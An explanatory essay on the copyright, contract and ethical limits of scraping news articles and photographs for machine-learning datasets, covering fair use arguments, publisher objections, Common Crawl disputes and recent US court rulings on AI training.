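# Scraping News Articles and Photographs for Machine-Learning Datasets: Legal and Ethical Limits

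## What a news dataset copies and who holds the rights

A news dataset is a collection of articles, photographs or both, gathered from news websites for machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by processing examples. University groups and companies build these datasets to develop systems that summarise text, answer questions or write captions for pictures. They usually collect the material by scraping, which *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) defines as the automated collection, over the internet, of data meant for display on a web page or in an app. Scraping is nearly as old as the web. In 1993, an early scraper from MIT called the World Wide Web Wanderer followed links from page to page to measure the web's growth.

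Dataset builders often collect news articles and photographs without asking the publishers. Whether they may do so depends partly on copyright and contract, and partly on what they owe the people who produced the news or appear in it. Most of the argument is about what the builder copies, who owns it, and what the builder does with it afterwards.

### Why researchers want news

By 2008, nearly all programs that labelled pictures with keywords had learned from the Corel database, a set of 600 CD-ROMs that each held about 100 images on a single topic. Feng and Lapata (2008), in *Automatic Image Annotation Using Auxiliary Text Information*, doubted that such tidy material would prepare a program for ordinary pictures, and labelling more by hand was expensive. They downloaded 3,361 articles from the BBC News website, each with a picture and a caption, and used the captions as labels that journalists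 had already written. The pictures were small, usually 203 by 152 pixels, and the captions averaged about five words. In a hand check of 240 random pairs, the caption expressed the content of the picture 90% of the time. The captions were still strange labels, though, and one picture in an article about farm subsidies was captioned "Marcin and Florent face intense competition from outside Europe", which nobody could work out from the picture alone.

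Later researchers wanted the context that comes with news photographs. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues, 2016) separates descriptions, which state what a viewer can see, from captions, which supply context that a viewer cannot see. Descriptions are cheap to commission (one project the paper mentions paid a cent apiece), but a news caption needs a writer who knows what happened. *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) adds that the captioning programs of the time lacked the names of people and places and wrote shorter, less varied sentences than people do. The article published with a news photograph contains the names and the background, in a vocabulary that changes with events.

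News datasets grew quickly. Biten and colleagues introduced GoodNews, a dataset of New York Times articles and pictures, in *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (2019). Tran and colleagues counted 257,033 articles and 462,642 pictures in the copy they could download. They also noticed that a general-purpose extraction tool had cut many of the articles short, often losing the opening paragraphs, which tend to matter most for a caption. Their own dataset, NYTimes800k, has 444,914 articles and 792,971 pictures from 2005 to 2019. Its articles average 974 words, against 451 in GoodNews. Excerpts are a defect for this kind of research, so researchers have an incentive to copy whole articles.

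A more recent dataset, *MUNIChus* (2026), also uses the BBC as a source, because of its editorial standards. The paper describes this captioning benchmark in nine languages as covering more than 700,000 images, but its training and test counts add up to 154,307, from 58,663 articles. Even the smaller figure is about 46 times the number of images Feng and Lapata took from the BBC.

### One page and its owners

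Copyright gives its owner the exclusive rights to copy an original work, adapt it, distribute copies of it, and perform or display it in public. These rights arise automatically once the author has written the text down or taken the picture. In *Copyright*, a chapter for researchers who analyse texts by computer, Bamman, Butler and colleagues warn against the common mistake of assuming that a work anyone can read online is therefore in the public domain, meaning that copyright does not cover it.

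Suppose that a regional newspaper puts up a page about a bridge that engineers have closed. It has an article by a staff reporter, a sidebar on the bridge's history by a freelancer, a staff photograph of the cracked pier, and a wire photograph of the transport minister, meaning a picture that an agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press supplies to many outlets. A scraper takes all of it in one request or a handful. Under United States law the layers usually look like this:

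| What the scraper copies | Who usually owns it | Does copyright protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reporter's article | The newspaper | Yes, the wording |
| Freelancer's sidebar | The freelancer, unless a signed contract says otherwise | Yes, the wording |
| Headline | Nobody | Usually not; it is too short |
| Captions | The newspaper, or the agency if it wrote them | A full sentence or two, often; a bare name, no |
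| Staff photograph | The newspaper | Yes |
| Wire photograph | The agency or its photographer | Yes |
| Byline and photo credits | Nobody | No, though a separate rule restricts removing them |
| The facts (date of closure, width of the crack) | Nobody | No |

The staff material belongs to the paper because the law treats an employer as the author of what employees create in their jobs. By contrast, under the statute set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, a freelancer owns the contribution and can transfer ownership only in a signed document. Without an express transfer, the law presumes that the publisher acquired only the privilege of running the piece in that issue or edition, a revision of it, or a later issue or edition in the same series.

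US law treats a news site as a collective work, an assembly of separate works, and protects the publisher's creative selection and arrangement of the parts even where some of them belong to other people. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website (GRNW)*, a publisher can register a month of updates in one application, but the registration covers an individual article or photograph only if the publisher fully owns it and published it there first. *Who Qualifies for Group Registration of News Website Updates*, a guide to the 2026 version of the scheme, tells publishers to work out which photographs, feeds and wire stories they must leave out of the claim. The Office does not check who owns the individual pieces, so a dataset builder who looks up the registration will not learn which of the two photographs on the bridge page belongs to the paper.

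Copyright does not protect facts, even those that took years of work to gather. Bamman and colleagues give the example of a historian's day-by-day chronology of military actions in the Vietnam War. Others may reuse the facts in the chronology, but the historian's way of expressing them stays protected. Similarly, a dataset builder may record that a bridge closed on a Tuesday, and may do the same for every closure in the country, but copyright still protects the reporters' sentences about the closures. Facts about the articles and captions themselves are also free to use. Tran and colleagues report that proper nouns make up 22% of the caption words in NYTimes800k, and anyone can repeat that figure without infringing the copyright in the captions.

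The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* also excludes names, titles, short phrases and web addresses from protection, though other countries may take a different position. A news page may also contain material with no copyright owner, such as a photograph taken by a US federal employee on official duty. The word "data" tends to blur these distinctions because it suggests a collection of facts, while most of what a news scraper collects is someone's writing or pictures.

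### Licences, terms of service and robots.txt

A licence is permission from a copyright owner to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, usually on conditions such as payment or credit. It may be granted to a single customer or, like a Creative Commons licence, offered to everyone on standard terms. Only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can grant a licence. The newspaper can license its staff photograph of the pier, but not the agency's picture of the minister unless the agency has given it that right.

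Terms of service are the conditions a website sets for its visitors. They are binding only as a contract, so a visitor must have agreed to them, and courts have disagreed about when visiting a page counts as agreement. A contract can restrict more than copyright does, including the automated collection of facts. A newspaper's terms can also cover photographs on its pages whose copyright belongs to someone else. A dataset builder can therefore breach a site's terms without infringing copyright, or infringe copyright without having agreed to any terms.

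Robots.txt is a file in which a site owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Martijn Koster wrote down the convention in 1994. The formal standard, the RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file alone is therefore not a contract or a licence, although some legal systems may treat it as evidence of the owner's wishes.

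Copyright law also allows some copying without permission. In the United States, whether copying qualifies as fair use depends, case by case, on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Statutory exceptions for text and data mining, such as those in European Union law, allow copying for automated analysis, often under conditions.

### Four acts and four permissions

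A builder does up to four things with the bridge page. Collecting means downloading it. Storing means keeping the copy, and usually also stripping out the page code and shrinking the pictures. Training means running the material through a model so that the model adjusts to it. Redistributing means giving copies to other people, for instance by hosting the dataset for download.

The U.S. Copyright Office finds in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that assembling a training set plainly involves the right of reproduction, and that deleting the files afterwards does not change the infringement analysis. Training makes further copies, first in fast storage and then, in small batches, in working memory. Whether the copies in working memory count depends on how long they persist; one US appeals court held that a buffer which kept each piece of a broadcast for no more than 1.2 seconds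 did not hold a fixed copy. The Office released its report as a pre-publication version, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya has pointed out that future leadership might revise it. Margoni, Kretschmer and Oruç note in *Legal approaches to Data* that any digital copy, temporary or permanent, whole or partial, can also infringe under European law.

Distributing a model may also distribute images it was trained on. One image generator, when prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced an image nearly identical to a portrait in its training data. The Office reasons that the portrait must exist in some form in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so copying the weights may also copy the portrait.

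Permission for one use of a work does not cover other uses, because the owner's rights are separate. Under the US statute, an owner may transfer any of the exclusive rights, or part of one, and keep the rest. A newspaper may have bought only the right to show the minister's photograph on its site. A university library may have paid for a database that its staff can read and analyse but not republish. Fair use must also be assessed separately for each use. Bamman and colleagues, writing in 2021, before the current lawsuits over generative AI, thought it well settled that a researcher may copy whole works to analyse them. But they insist that publishing the resulting dataset needs its own fair use analysis, which considers how much text the public would receive and whether it could replace the original.

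The New York Times digitised articles from its print edition and put them in a database where readers could retrieve each one separately. Freelance writers, including Jonathan Tasini, sued, and in 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Works Owned by One or More Creators*, the online articles infringed copyright because readers saw them individually, outside their original context. The newspaper had the right to print the articles, but not to distribute them individually. A machine-learning dataset also stores articles separately from the editions they appeared in, so a dataset builder who has the publisher's permission may still need the freelancer's.

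### Why photographs are harder than text

A dataset builder can cut an article down to a 500-word extract, a word count or a list of the places it mentions, and each step down reduces what a reader could get from the dataset instead of from the newspaper. Photographs are hard to reduce this way, because even a thumbnail shows the whole composition, as the small BBC pictures of 2008 did. Courts have accepted the copying of entire works where the purpose required it, as when Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable, but Google showed the public only snippets of about an eighth of a page. A photograph has no obvious equivalent of a snippet that would still be useful for captioning.

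Pictures are also more likely than articles to belong to someone other than the publisher. The difference varies by newspaper, but a collection of several hundred thousand news images will almost certainly mix staff, freelance and agency work, so a single agreement with the newspaper cannot clear the rights to all of it.

News agencies earn part of their income by licensing photographs, so a dataset builder who takes one without paying is taking something already on sale. This matters for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. The owner of a wire photograph can point to existing customers and prices for copies of that picture, whereas an author objecting to unlicensed analysis of a novel may have to argue that a market would have developed. Licensing a photograph for editorial use is different from licensing it for machine learning, however, so the existence of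 the first market does not settle whether the second deserves protection.

Finally, the photographs show people. According to *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (2023), 56% of the images in GoodNews and 57% of those in NYTimes800k contain faces, and 68% of the captions in each dataset contain a person's name. Tran and colleagues' captioning model cuts out up to four faces from each picture and uses a face-recognition network to turn each one into a list of 512 numbers, so that it can put the right name in the caption. The minister on the bridge page presumably expects press photographers, but a resident photographed beside the pier and named in the caption may have expected neither the photograph nor this use of it. Neither of them owns a share of the copyright.

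## Three views on building datasets from the news without permission

People disagree about whether dataset builders need permission to copy news articles and photographs. Some copyright scholars and library associations think builders may train on publicly accessible pages without permission. News publishers and press photographers think builders must ask, and usually pay, before copying. Many university librarians and researchers think scholars may copy articles to analyse them but should not share or sell the copies. These groups overlap more than the lawsuits suggest, since several well-known defenders of unlicensed training would still hold companies to stricter rules than universities.

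### No permission is needed

The legal case for training without permission depends on non-expressive use, which means copying a work for a purpose that does not communicate its wording or images to anyone. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has written about such copying since 2009 and summarized the argument in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023). If a program copies an article only to extract facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect, and its output does not reproduce the article's wording, readers get no substitute for the article. U.S. courts have accepted such copying as fair use in cases on search engines, plagiarism detectors and the reverse engineering of software. Sag argues that training a language model usually falls into the same category.

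Sag supports this by describing how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on a vast amount of scraped text to predict the next word. Before training, the model was as likely to complete the phrase "one of the most common" with "watermelon" as with "misconceptions". Training adjusted the model's weights towards better guesses, and no single article accounts for the result. Sag therefore compares the model to a student who learns from texts rather than a scribe who copies them. In a footnote, Sag admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a student can ask questions while a model only reduces its errors. On this account, a model that works as intended copies nothing, and all the copying happens when the dataset builder assembles and prepares the training set. The U.S. Copyright Office disagrees on this detail, finding that training itself makes further copies.

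Library associations have taken the same side. In July 2023 the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American library associations on copyright policy, declared that ingesting works to create language models "or other AI training databases generally is a fair use" (reproduced in Currier, 2024, *Library Copyright Alliance Principles for Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*). In *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*, the alliance also criticised plans for new licensing regimes, and in its *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) it repeated that existing law is adequate. The international library federation, IFLA (2025), has asked publishers not to use contracts to block copyright exceptions that library users already have. This request is narrower than the American declaration because it leaves open how far those exceptions extend.

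*Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024), by Deven Desai, who teaches law and ethics at Georgia Tech, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there, adds a practical argument about terms of service. The New York Times forbids using its content to develop any software without written consent, and Desai and Riedl call such a definition of training "so broad as to be absurd". Suppose a researcher suspects the Times of slanted reporting and wants to check by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on its articles. The researcher would need the newspaper's consent to scrape the articles, write code to analyse them, and keep the copies others would need to check the result. The Times could therefore refuse to let anyone study it this way.

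Desai and Riedl also accuse the Times of doing what it forbids. Its data journalists used a clustering algorithm to sort Republican voters into six groups, and analysed 424 Hallmark and Lifetime holiday films with the help of the film database IMDb and "internet recaps". Desai and Riedl argue that, by the newspaper's own standard, the reporters should have asked the recap sites for permission. This accusation is weaker than the bias example, because the voter data came from the newspaper's own survey and Desai and Riedl do not know whether the reporters checked the recap sites' terms. But even a newspaper that always asks permission can write terms that stop people from studying it.

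They conclude that scraping for training should count as fair use, whatever a site's terms or robots.txt file say, provided that the content is not behind a paywall. They do not extend this to material that a company obtained unlawfully. They write that OpenAI took some 290,000 titles from shadow libraries, websites that host illegal copies of books, when it could have bought the books new for about $5.8 million. They also leave image generators out of their analysis because the technical and legal issues differ, so someone building a photograph dataset cannot rely on their article without further argument.

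Rich Skrenta has put the position more bluntly. He runs Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages into a free public archive since 2008, and he told The Atlantic in November 2025 that publishers "shouldn't have put" their content on the internet if they did not want it there. Sag, Desai and Riedl do not go so far, since they all argue from fair use, which presupposes that copyright still applies to a published page.

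Publishers answer that the Copyright Act contains no category of non-expressive use. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a trade body for nearly 2,000 news and magazine publishers, made this point to a federal advisory committee on AI by resubmitting comments from 2020. Because the right to reproduce a work is a separate right, a copy on a server can infringe even if nobody ever reads it. This is a good answer to the boldest form of the argument, which more than 100 scholars made in a brief quoted by Samberg and Hennesy (2019) in *Law and Literacy in Non-Consumptive Text Mining*. They told a court that automated extraction of data "does not infringe the statutory rights of the copyright holder". It does not refute Sag's form, which relies on fair use, a defence for copying that would otherwise infringe.

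Some scholars who accept the older court cases raise a more damaging objection. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a law article on how companies build and supply generative AI, explains that those cases judge copying by its final use. A search result or a plagiarism report does not use the author's expression, so the copying that led to it is harmless too. The article concludes that this reasoning "does not work" for models that can generate expressive works. A chatbot, unlike a search index, can write a story about a bridge closure. Support for unlicensed training also varies with the purpose. The same article cites Amanda Levendowski, who has argued that fair use can help to correct bias in training datasets, but also that training for facial recognition should not be fair use. That exception matters for news pictures because more than half of those in GoodNews and NYTimes800k contain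 faces.

Sag concedes much of the objection, accepting that whether training is non-expressive depends on what the model produces. If ordinary, foreseeable use of a model leads to infringing text, the rationale no longer applies, and Sag sees no obvious argument to replace it, "except perhaps in the non-commercial research sector". Sag replied in 2023 that memorisation, in which a model reproduces parts of its training data, is very rare and that developers regard it as a fault to fix.

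This reply helps a company that controls its model more than it helps someone who only builds datasets. A builder who releases 400,000 articles does not know what others will train on them or what safeguards they will add, so the builder cannot promise that the eventual use will be non-expressive. The risk of reproduction is also higher for some photographs than for most text. According to Sag, image generators are most likely to reproduce a picture when the training data contains duplicates of it with the same description. A wire photograph that a hundred outlets publish with the agency's caption is a good example. Removing duplicates is one of the few precautions a dataset builder can take without knowing anything about the model.

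### Owners must be asked first

Publishers start from the ordinary rule that copying requires permission. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance sent Common Crawl a letter headed *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), with a long list of websites to add to its register of owners who do not want their pages copied. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers took part, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. But the Alliance insisted that no copyright holder "is required to opt-out" of unauthorised copying. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported that lawyers for another trade body, Digital Content Next, told Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

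Publishers also say that opt-out policies "do not work", and the News/Media Alliance has urged the US government to resist foreign laws that rely on them. A robots.txt rule can stop a cooperative crawler from making new copies, but it doesn't remove those already made. Some Alliance members had asked Common Crawl to remove old material more than two and a half years before the letter, without success. Common Crawl agreed to remove New York Times articles, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that they were still available. Skrenta denied lying to publishers and said that removal was slow and incomplete because of the archive's technical design. In its announcement of the register, Common Crawl promised to honour "legitimate opt-out requests" and encouraged publishers to use robots.txt. The Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, was not persuaded and urged it to "act like the good actor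 they claim to be" in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

The economic argument is that reporting costs money and copying it costs almost nothing. In its 2020 comments, the News/Media Alliance reported that publishers' revenues had fallen by 58% since 2005 and that newsroom jobs had fallen from over 72,000 to about 37,900. It argued that technology companies should pay for the articles that train their programs, just as they pay for the electricity that runs their computers. The decline began long before chatbots, and the Alliance mostly blamed the platforms that control online advertising. The figures show that publishers can ill afford to lose more income, but not how much of it AI training takes away.

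The stronger part of the economic case concerns competition. In 1998 Google said it wanted people to leave its website as quickly as possible for the pages it had found. In 2011 its chief executive told the US Senate that answering a question directly was better because users "don't have to click anywhere". The Alliance cited both statements in 2020 to argue that products trained on news increasingly keep readers away from the sites that reported it. Local publishers have since taken up the argument. In November 2026 Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) announced a court brief from groups outside the case, which argues that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism.

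David Carson, a photographer at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, puts the complaint more sharply, dismissing the fair use defence in the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships' *Theft is not fair use* with the words "it's theft". To find out whether AI companies had used the newspaper's pictures, he tested ChatGPT on a photograph that his colleague Robert Cohen took during the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. After six prompts, it produced an image so similar that, Carson says, an audience of about 100 people gasped when they saw the two side by side. One test of a famous picture is limited evidence. Cohen's photograph belonged to a collection that won a Pulitzer Prize, and there are presumably many copies of it online, a condition under which Sag expects copying. A model might never reproduce an ordinary staff photograph, but photographers earn the most from widely recognised pictures.

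The main difficulty for publishers is that anyone may reuse the facts they report, although finding those facts is often the most expensive part of journalism. Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* quotes experts who think that news organisations suing AI companies must show that chatbots use their prose, or that the practice dilutes the market for journalism by people. The Alliance answers that training needs the wording. It argued that language models such as BERT, which Google used to interpret search queries, are "exquisitely reliant on the precise grammar and word selection" of the text. That is a fair reply about training. But publishers lose readers because of what the finished product tells people, and a chatbot that reports in its own words that a bridge closed on Tuesday is reusing a fact, which anyone may do.

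Sag describes an argument that might close this gap. A court could find it unfair to systematically extract unprotected material from a website and use it to replace the website, especially if this would destroy the incentive to produce the material. Sag calls the argument plausible but does not endorse it, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving facts free for anyone to use encourages competition.

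Desai and Riedl raise a different objection, that asking everyone for permission would be unworkable. For example, a television producer who cleared a song for broadcast, but not for video or streaming, may be unable to release the programme in those forms years later. They expect the same problem with licences that allow one kind of training or software and forbid another. News pages seem especially prone to it, because even the bridge page has a newspaper, a freelancer and a photo agency among its owners. Desai and Riedl also argue that the availability of a licence doesn't oblige a builder to buy one, because a builder whose use is fair doesn't need a licence.

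Publishers reply that the licensing market already works. The News/Media Alliance points to its members' early deals with AI companies and to a voluntary collective licence that lets many publishers license together. Carson lists the Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal, Hearst and the Post-Dispatch's parent company among the organisations with AI deals, but fears that they have sold too cheaply. These agreements are good evidence that a large company can license news, but weaker evidence that a doctoral student could get permission for a few thousand articles.

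### Research may copy but should not pass copies on

The intermediate position appears mostly in advice for researchers. Samberg and Hennesy, writing as university librarians, imagine a scholar who builds a private database of poems written after the Second World War and uses statistical methods to study their syntax. Courts had already accepted a searchable database of nearly ten million scanned books at HathiTrust, a digital library, where users could find out which pages contained a word but could not read them. The poetry scholar could open the files and read every poem. Samberg and Hennesy argue that building the database is still fair because the decision should depend on how the scholar actually uses the poems.

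Like Bamman and colleagues, they judge publication of the database separately, because it may amount to "pure duplication" of protected texts. They say there is no formula, but suggest that a scholar who publishes a couple of annotated 500-word excerpts from whole books, so that others can test an algorithm, may be within fair use, while one who republishes several annotated chapters may not. Someone who accepts this distinction can consistently defend the collection of NYTimes800k and oppose posting its articles for download.

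The scholar also wants poetry reviews from The New York Times, whose terms forbid scraping. It is uncertain whether a court would hold the scholar to those terms, so Samberg and Hennesy look for other sources. A university library may subscribe to the same articles through ProQuest, a commercial database, under a licence that permits text mining. The newspaper also has an official API, but it supplies information about articles, not their full text. If neither source will do, they advise the scholar to follow a site's robots.txt file as good practice, whatever its legal force. They also warn that mass downloading in breach of a library's licence can lead the supplier to block access for all off-campus users.

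Brown and colleagues give a further reason to treat research differently. A website owner who sues for breach of contract usually has to show harm, and companies typically point to unfair competition, which is less convincing when the scraper is a university project with nothing to sell. Brown and colleagues still think it will almost never be possible to reach "zero" legal risk without damaging the research. University ethics boards generally do not consider legal risk, and university lawyers represent the university, so a student who runs the scraper may need separate advice.

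Researchers who build news scrapers have begun to include these views in their papers. *FUNDUS* (Dallabetta, Dobberstein et al., 2024) presents a free program with hand-written extraction rules for 39 news publishers, which the researchers used to extract more than two million articles from CC-News, Common Crawl's news archive. In their ethics statement, they note that independent newspapers need income and that companies have often used news for profit without consent. Fundus therefore has an option to collect only articles outside paywalls, and its developers urge non-commercial use. They also acknowledge that not every rights-holder approved the copying of articles in CC-News.

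The statement is candid but not binding. Dallabetta and colleagues released Fundus under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, so a company may ignore the request without breaching the licence. Users can also leave the paywall option off. Fundus is a program that helps people collect articles, which is different from a dataset that contains them, but it draws on an archive whose purpose is to distribute copies. Researchers may therefore depend on an organisation that redistributes millions of articles, even if they redistribute none themselves.

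Publishers use this dependence in their arguments. The News/Media Alliance's letter to Common Crawl repeats the charge of "data laundering", in which a non-profit collects material in the name of research and companies then train commercial products on it. The Alliance calculated from tax filings that over 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024 came from donors with direct or close ties to leading generative AI companies or data brokers. Tobitt gives a different impression of its finances, describing its main funder as a family foundation connected with its founder, Gil Elbaz. The letter's argument depends only on the uncontested fact that AI companies have used the archive, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl.

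Defenders of research copying can answer that this justifies restricting redistribution, which they already favour, but not stopping scholars from making private copies. Desai and Riedl agree that the label matters less than what the researcher does next. They think fair use should protect a model that a researcher publishes and uses in limited academic settings, but that this changes once the researcher hopes to start or sell a company. They consider OpenAI's early non-profit ideals "no shield once the company took a commercial turn".

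Scientists complain instead that other people cannot check results if the researcher keeps the data private. Word counts can replace the full text in some studies, and several libraries publish them. But as Samberg and Hennesy admit, nobody can search for an exact eight-word phrase in a collection that contains only three-word sequences. Desai and Riedl suggest a repository for books, run with libraries, that would keep the files and let researchers train models on them without receiving copies. HathiTrust already offers something similar for public-domain works. A similar news repository could also hold photographs, although somebody would have to pay for it and persuade the publishers.

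### Where the views part

Better evidence about what models produce would settle the training question for some people but not others. If experiments showed that ordinary prompts often produce copies of articles, Sag's argument would fail by its own standard. The News/Media Alliance holds that taking in large volumes of news without a licence infringes copyright even if the company never publishes anything similar, so proof that models never reproduce articles would not change its position. Samberg and Hennesy wrote in 2019 about finding patterns in texts, and their reasoning does not automatically apply to a model that writes news.

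Sag is closer to the librarians than to the AI companies on how much research status should matter. Sag would give much more weight to unlawful access, ignored robots.txt files and breached terms when the user is commercial, and argues that banning academic work on illegal collections "will generally not benefit copyright owners". The Alliance made no exception for research when it asked Common Crawl to prohibit the use of its archive for AI purposes, so a university group training a model for a paper would lose access along with OpenAI. Sag and the Alliance disagree about whether a private research copy does the owner any harm, and whether the owner's right to refuse is enough reason to forbid it.

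Desai and Riedl want courts to disregard terms of service when the content is open and the use is fair. Samberg and Hennesy think a contract can take away rights that copyright law would otherwise leave to the researcher, and they advise people to look for terms before they start. Publishers write terms for their own readers, and they also want Common Crawl to adopt terms for people who download its archive and to enforce them.

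Whether a dataset builder may share copies is a harder question than defenders of unlicensed training usually acknowledge, because a downloaded article contains the full original text and anyone can read it. Sag's argument covers copying that leads to a non-expressive result, and posting the articles themselves does not obviously qualify. The sharpest current dispute is about selling copies. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*, reports a lawsuit in which the newspapers accuse Brave of selling scraped articles to AI companies and getting round paywalls. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* takes its title from their accusation. A free academic download differs from a sale, but in both cases someone other than the publisher decides who receives the article.

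The views also differ on what a dataset's licence can achieve. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to state publicly that it does not own the scraped content and "cannot authorize its use". Common Crawl's terms, as quoted in the letter, make users responsible for claims of copyright infringement and for what they do with AI. These terms determine who pays if an owner sues, but they do not give users the owner's permission. Fundus's MIT licence is sound because it covers software its developers wrote themselves.

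Finally, people who agree about the law may disagree about what else a dataset builder should do. Brown and colleagues ask researchers to limit the load on the websites they scrape and to consider whether the people in the data expected anyone to study them. Desai and Riedl remind computer scientists that "just because they can do something, does not mean they should". Carson wants publishers, photographers and writers to receive a fair share of the wealth that AI companies have made from their work, and Dallabetta and colleagues also call for fair compensation. Neither Carson nor Dallabetta and colleagues say what a university project that earns nothing should pay a newspaper.

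## Whether training on news articles is fair use in the United States

The United States has no statute on training models with news articles. Courts decide whether a particular act of copying was fair use by weighing four factors, usually after the copyright owner has sued. In the largest case about news, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and the judge had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. Dataset builders therefore have to reason from the four factors, older decisions about copying by computer, and three 2025 rulings on AI training, one of which an appeals court affirmed in September 2026.

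### The four factors

The fair use section of the Copyright Act lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may be fair. It also sets out four factors for courts to consider, which the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes. They are "the purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work the user copied; and the effect of the use on the work's "potential market" or value. Courts weigh the factors together, so a defendant can lose on one and still win. The Supreme Court once called the market effect the most important factor, and has since stressed the purpose of the use as well.

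To assess the purpose of a use, judges ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end instead of replacing the original. OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the publishers wrote their articles to engage readers, while the company copied them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The publishers reply, in a brief summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), that both sides deliver news to readers. Because OpenAI is describing the training and the publishers are describing the chatbot, the answer depends a good deal on which of these uses the judge considers.

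The nature of the work, one of the fair use factors, favours copying more when the work is factual, though it rarely decides a case. OpenAI points to the items in the publishers' claim with the least original expression, including the sports results of 13 July 1941 and the Colorado snow totals for 19 October 2023. A long investigative feature contains far more original expression than a snow table, and a press photograph arguably does too.

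The amount copied seems to weigh against fair use for any news dataset, because builders copy whole articles. OpenAI argues that the relevant amount is what reaches the public, and that its models are designed not to display the articles. Someone who posts a dataset for download cannot make this argument, because the download gives the public the articles themselves.

Publishers can claim several kinds of market harm, and judges disagree about which of them count. A model might reproduce an article, so readers don't need to buy it. It might answer a question using facts from the article, which anyone may reuse. The publisher might lose fees that AI companies would otherwise pay to train on its archive. Or cheap machine-written news might crowd out journalism by people, which lawyers call market dilution.

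### Google Books, HathiTrust and Meltwater

The case against OpenAI and Microsoft is before a federal court in Manhattan, which must follow the rulings of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The Second Circuit decided the two precedents that help AI companies most.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit separately examined three uses of scanned books and found each one fair: making them searchable, showing snippets, and letting each participating library download copies of the books it had submitted. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and the plaintiffs' researchers could extract only about 16% of a book. The court accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but held that copyright does not protect authors from losing a sale because a snippet gave the reader a historical fact.

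A year earlier, in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, the same court had approved the digital library's full-text search. It also let HathiTrust give the full text to people with print disabilities. The court didn't consider that use transformative, but publishers served those readers so poorly that the copying did little harm to the market.

The publishers' best older case is *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, scraped news sites and sold subscribers excerpts of the articles that matched their search terms. Each excerpt included the headline and opening words, where reporters try to put the gist. A federal court in Manhattan held that this was not fair use because Meltwater was repackaging news for paying customers in competition with companies that bought licences from the Associated Press, and its subscribers rarely clicked through to the articles.

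A private corpus that nobody reads resembles HathiTrust's search index, while a chatbot that tells subscribers what happened today looks more like Meltwater's service. The OpenAI case is difficult because one company did both. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* has significantly undermined the decisions that OpenAI cites. That case concerned a magazine licence for Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The Supreme Court found that the licence served much the same purpose as Goldsmith's own licences to magazines, so the new meaning Warhol had added was not enough. The Court did not overrule Google Books, which still binds the Manhattan judge.

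### The three training rulings

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion, written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Ross, a startup competing with Westlaw, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. It hired another company to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

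On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed Thomson Reuters' win in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and had used its headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

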